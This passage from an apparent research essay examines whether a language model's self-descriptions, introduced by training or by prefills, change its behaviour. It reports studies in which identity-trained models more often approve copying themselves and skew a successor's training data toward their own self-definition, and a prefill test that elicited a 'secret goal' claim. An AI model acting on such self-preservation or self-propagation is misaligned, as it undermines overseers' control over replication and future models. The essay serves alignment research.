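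Behaviour on other tasks changed too. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained to be "incapable" were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely as "capable" ones to choose "I don't know". Prompts containing the descriptions reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The prompt results are good evidence that a description in a model's input can affect tasks it doesn't mention. They don't show whether it matters that the model wrote the description, because the researchers supplied it as a prompt and not as the model's own earlier statement.

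The questionnaire results may also have different causes in the trained and prompted models. When Wu and colleagues controlled for how closely each reply resembled the training text, the effect of the trained belief remained (a coefficient of 0.51), while the effect of the prompted character description fell from 0.28 to 0.02. The prompted models may have been choosing replies that sounded like the prompt, since some of the descriptions named patterns that the questionnaire measures.

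The researchers compared the probabilities that each trained model assigned to ready-made answers. The models wrote nothing during these tests, so none could call itself incapable before choosing "I don't know". In the formula, q was therefore zero for every trained model. None of the effect of training came through text the models wrote, so the change in the weights must account for all of it.

Hao and Ho found that training a model on a definition of "I" changes several other choices besides whether it accepts shutdown. In 15% of cases, untrained models approved making a copy of themselves that served no practical purpose. Models trained to identify with their weights, family, goal or preferences approved it in 42% to 53% of cases. When trained models could set the mix of training data for a successor, 67% to 88% of their responses raised the share that taught their own definition of "I".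 This work builds on an earlier finding that training models to claim to be conscious changes their preferences about shutdown, memory and monitoring.

These results show that training a model to describe itself in a certain way can change the choices it states in hypothetical scenarios. They don't show that the text of a self-description has a strong effect on those choices, because the training makes the model more likely to say "I am my weights" and could separately make it more likely to object when someone proposes deleting those weights. Unlike the models in Wu and colleagues' tests, these models wrote text, including a brief justification of each choice. Some of the effect may therefore come from a statement the model wrote before choosing, but the published rates don't separate that part from the direct effect of the weights.

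Prefills could help estimate how much of a training effect comes from the model stating its definition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trained model states its definition before choosing in 80% of runs, an untrained model never does, and training raises the rejection rate by 45 points. If inserting the definition into the untrained model's reasoning raises its rejection rate by 10 points, the estimate is 0.80 × 10 = 8 of the 45 points. The researcher should also replace the definition with a neutral sentence in the trained model's reasoning. If that lowers its rejection rate by 30 points, the estimate becomes 0.80 × 30 = 24. The gap between the two estimates would mean that training had changed how the definition affects the model's choice as well as how often the model states it.

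### Three interpretations of a shift or a null

Researchers who agree on the size of a prefill effect can still disagree about what it means. On the surface-narrative view, a self-description is a way of talking that the model learned in training, with little connection to how it acts. On the persona-inference view, it is evidence about which character the model is playing. On a third view, post-trained models treat their own output as actions, and so respond to it differently from other text.

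The comparison conditions help to distinguish these views. The table assumes that the outcome is an unrelated task, such as booking a restaurant.

| Effect of "I am a careful assistant" | View it favours | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Same as quoting another assistant | Surface narrative | The model may treat all assistants as alike. |
| Larger than the quotation, but the same as "The assistant is careful" | Persona inference | The model may follow text in its own turn more closely. |
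| Larger than both | Outputs as actions | The first-person sentence may be more natural in a reply. |
| None | Surface narrative | The model may have resisted the sentence. |

The surface-narrative view, that a model's self-descriptions have little to do with its behaviour, already has some support from Han and colleagues, who found that assigning personas changed models' self-reports far more reliably than their behaviour. If a prefilled self-description changed what a model did on an unrelated task, that would count against the view. Its defenders could reply that all text influences a language model, and that a sentence with the same effect when quoted has no special power as a self-description. That reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it has to give up the view's original claim.

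Even a large shift in behavior would not refute Šekrst's version of the view, because it concerns evidence. Šekrst argues that a statement is evidence of a model's inner state only if it is about that model and depends on the state it reports. A prefilled statement does not depend on that state, because the researcher chose it. If prefilling "I am a careful assistant" makes the model more careful, the description becomes more accurate, but only because it caused the carefulness.

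A null result is hard to interpret. When Marks and colleagues prefilled Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the remark about hiding a secret goal, the model named the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. It then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer. Defenders of the surface-narrative view can say that the self-description changed nothing, but defenders of persona inference can say that a character with a secret goal would answer in exactly this way. A better test would use a task where the goal would affect the answer, such as deciding what a factory should produce.

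The main evidence for persona inference comes from training. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. They also discuss inoculation prompting. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general, but this doesn't happen if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because code written on request isn't a sign of a malicious character.

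By the same reasoning, the prefill "I am a daring assistant" should lose most of its effect if the user asks the model to repeat it as a typing test, because the sentence then reveals nothing about the speaker. An equally large shift in behavior would suggest that the words themselves cause it, rather than what the model infers from them about the speaker.

Persona inference predicts what should happen as evidence about the Assistant's character builds up. This answers the objection that it explains any null result too easily, by saying that the model was already sure who the Assistant is. Suppose a careful character asks for missing details in 90% of tasks and a daring one in 30%, and that the daring one is 20 times as likely to say "I am a daring assistant". The table shows the expected rate of asking for two starting odds.

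| Starting odds, careful to daring | No statement | One statement | Three independent pieces of equally strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 89% | 80% | 31% |
| 9,999 to 1 | 90% | 90% | 63% |

In the second row, one sentence has almost no effect, but three independent pieces of evidence have a large one. Paraphrases of one sentence wouldn't be independent, so a researcher would need different signs of a daring character, such as a claim, a past decision and a remark about risk. If behaviour didn't change as these accumulated, strong starting odds would be a much less convincing explanation.

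The view that models treat their outputs as actions makes a less obvious prediction. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) compares two ways in which an agent can use its own past choices when it must find the best of several options. If the agent treats the choices as evidence, an option looks better merely because the agent has picked it. It tends to repeat itself and often settles on a bad option. If it treats them as interventions, it explores more and finds the best one. Applied to a self-statement s in a conversation c, the second approach means

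p(character | c, do(s)) = p(character | c)

If a model reasoned in this way, having called itself careful would not be evidence about its character. Its own trait claims should then have less effect than a narrator's description, which is the reverse of the usual expectation. A stated intention such as "I will ask before I book" is different because it is a plan, and an agent has more reason to follow its own plans than someone else's. If the view is right, the first person should strengthen intentions more than traits, so an experiment that tests only traits could miss what the first person adds.

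Wu and colleagues' training results give the view some indirect support. Training Llama-3.1-8B on reactions shifted its questionnaire answers by 22.0 points when the reactions were presented as its own replies and by 16.5 when they were presented as the thoughts of a person called Sam. First-person entries in a thought record shifted the answers by only 13.8 points, so the word "I" doesn't explain the difference. However, the formats also differed in other ways, and the model was trained on the replies rather than given them to read.

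One objection is that models recognise a character rather than their own actions. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that the further a persona is from the Assistant in the model's internal activity, the less often the Assistant claims to have written that persona's text (a correlation of −0.88). If so, "I am a daring assistant" might seem foreign because it is out of character, and the explanation would again be persona inference.

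Results from Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the character a model plays only partly explains why it continues its own text with more certainty. They told five models to speak as a pirate, and each continued its own pirate text with more certainty than the other models' pirate text. The same happened when the character was a scientist. But certainty was highest when a model wrote and read as the default Assistant, so the character matters too.

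They also found that in OLMo-3 32B, the difference between the model's own text and other text first appeared after fine-tuning on example replies, before any reinforcement learning. So a model doesn't need to learn from the consequences of its own outputs to develop this kind of recognition, although such learning was one of the reasons to expect it.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also warn that a model's behaviour after a prefill is not the same as its natural behaviour. If the model distinguishes its own output from inserted text, the inserted text can serve as evidence about the character even when the model's own statements don't, so a shift in behaviour after a prefill might overstate the effect of spontaneous trait claims. The thousand sampled self-descriptions are a better test of this view than any hand-written sentence.
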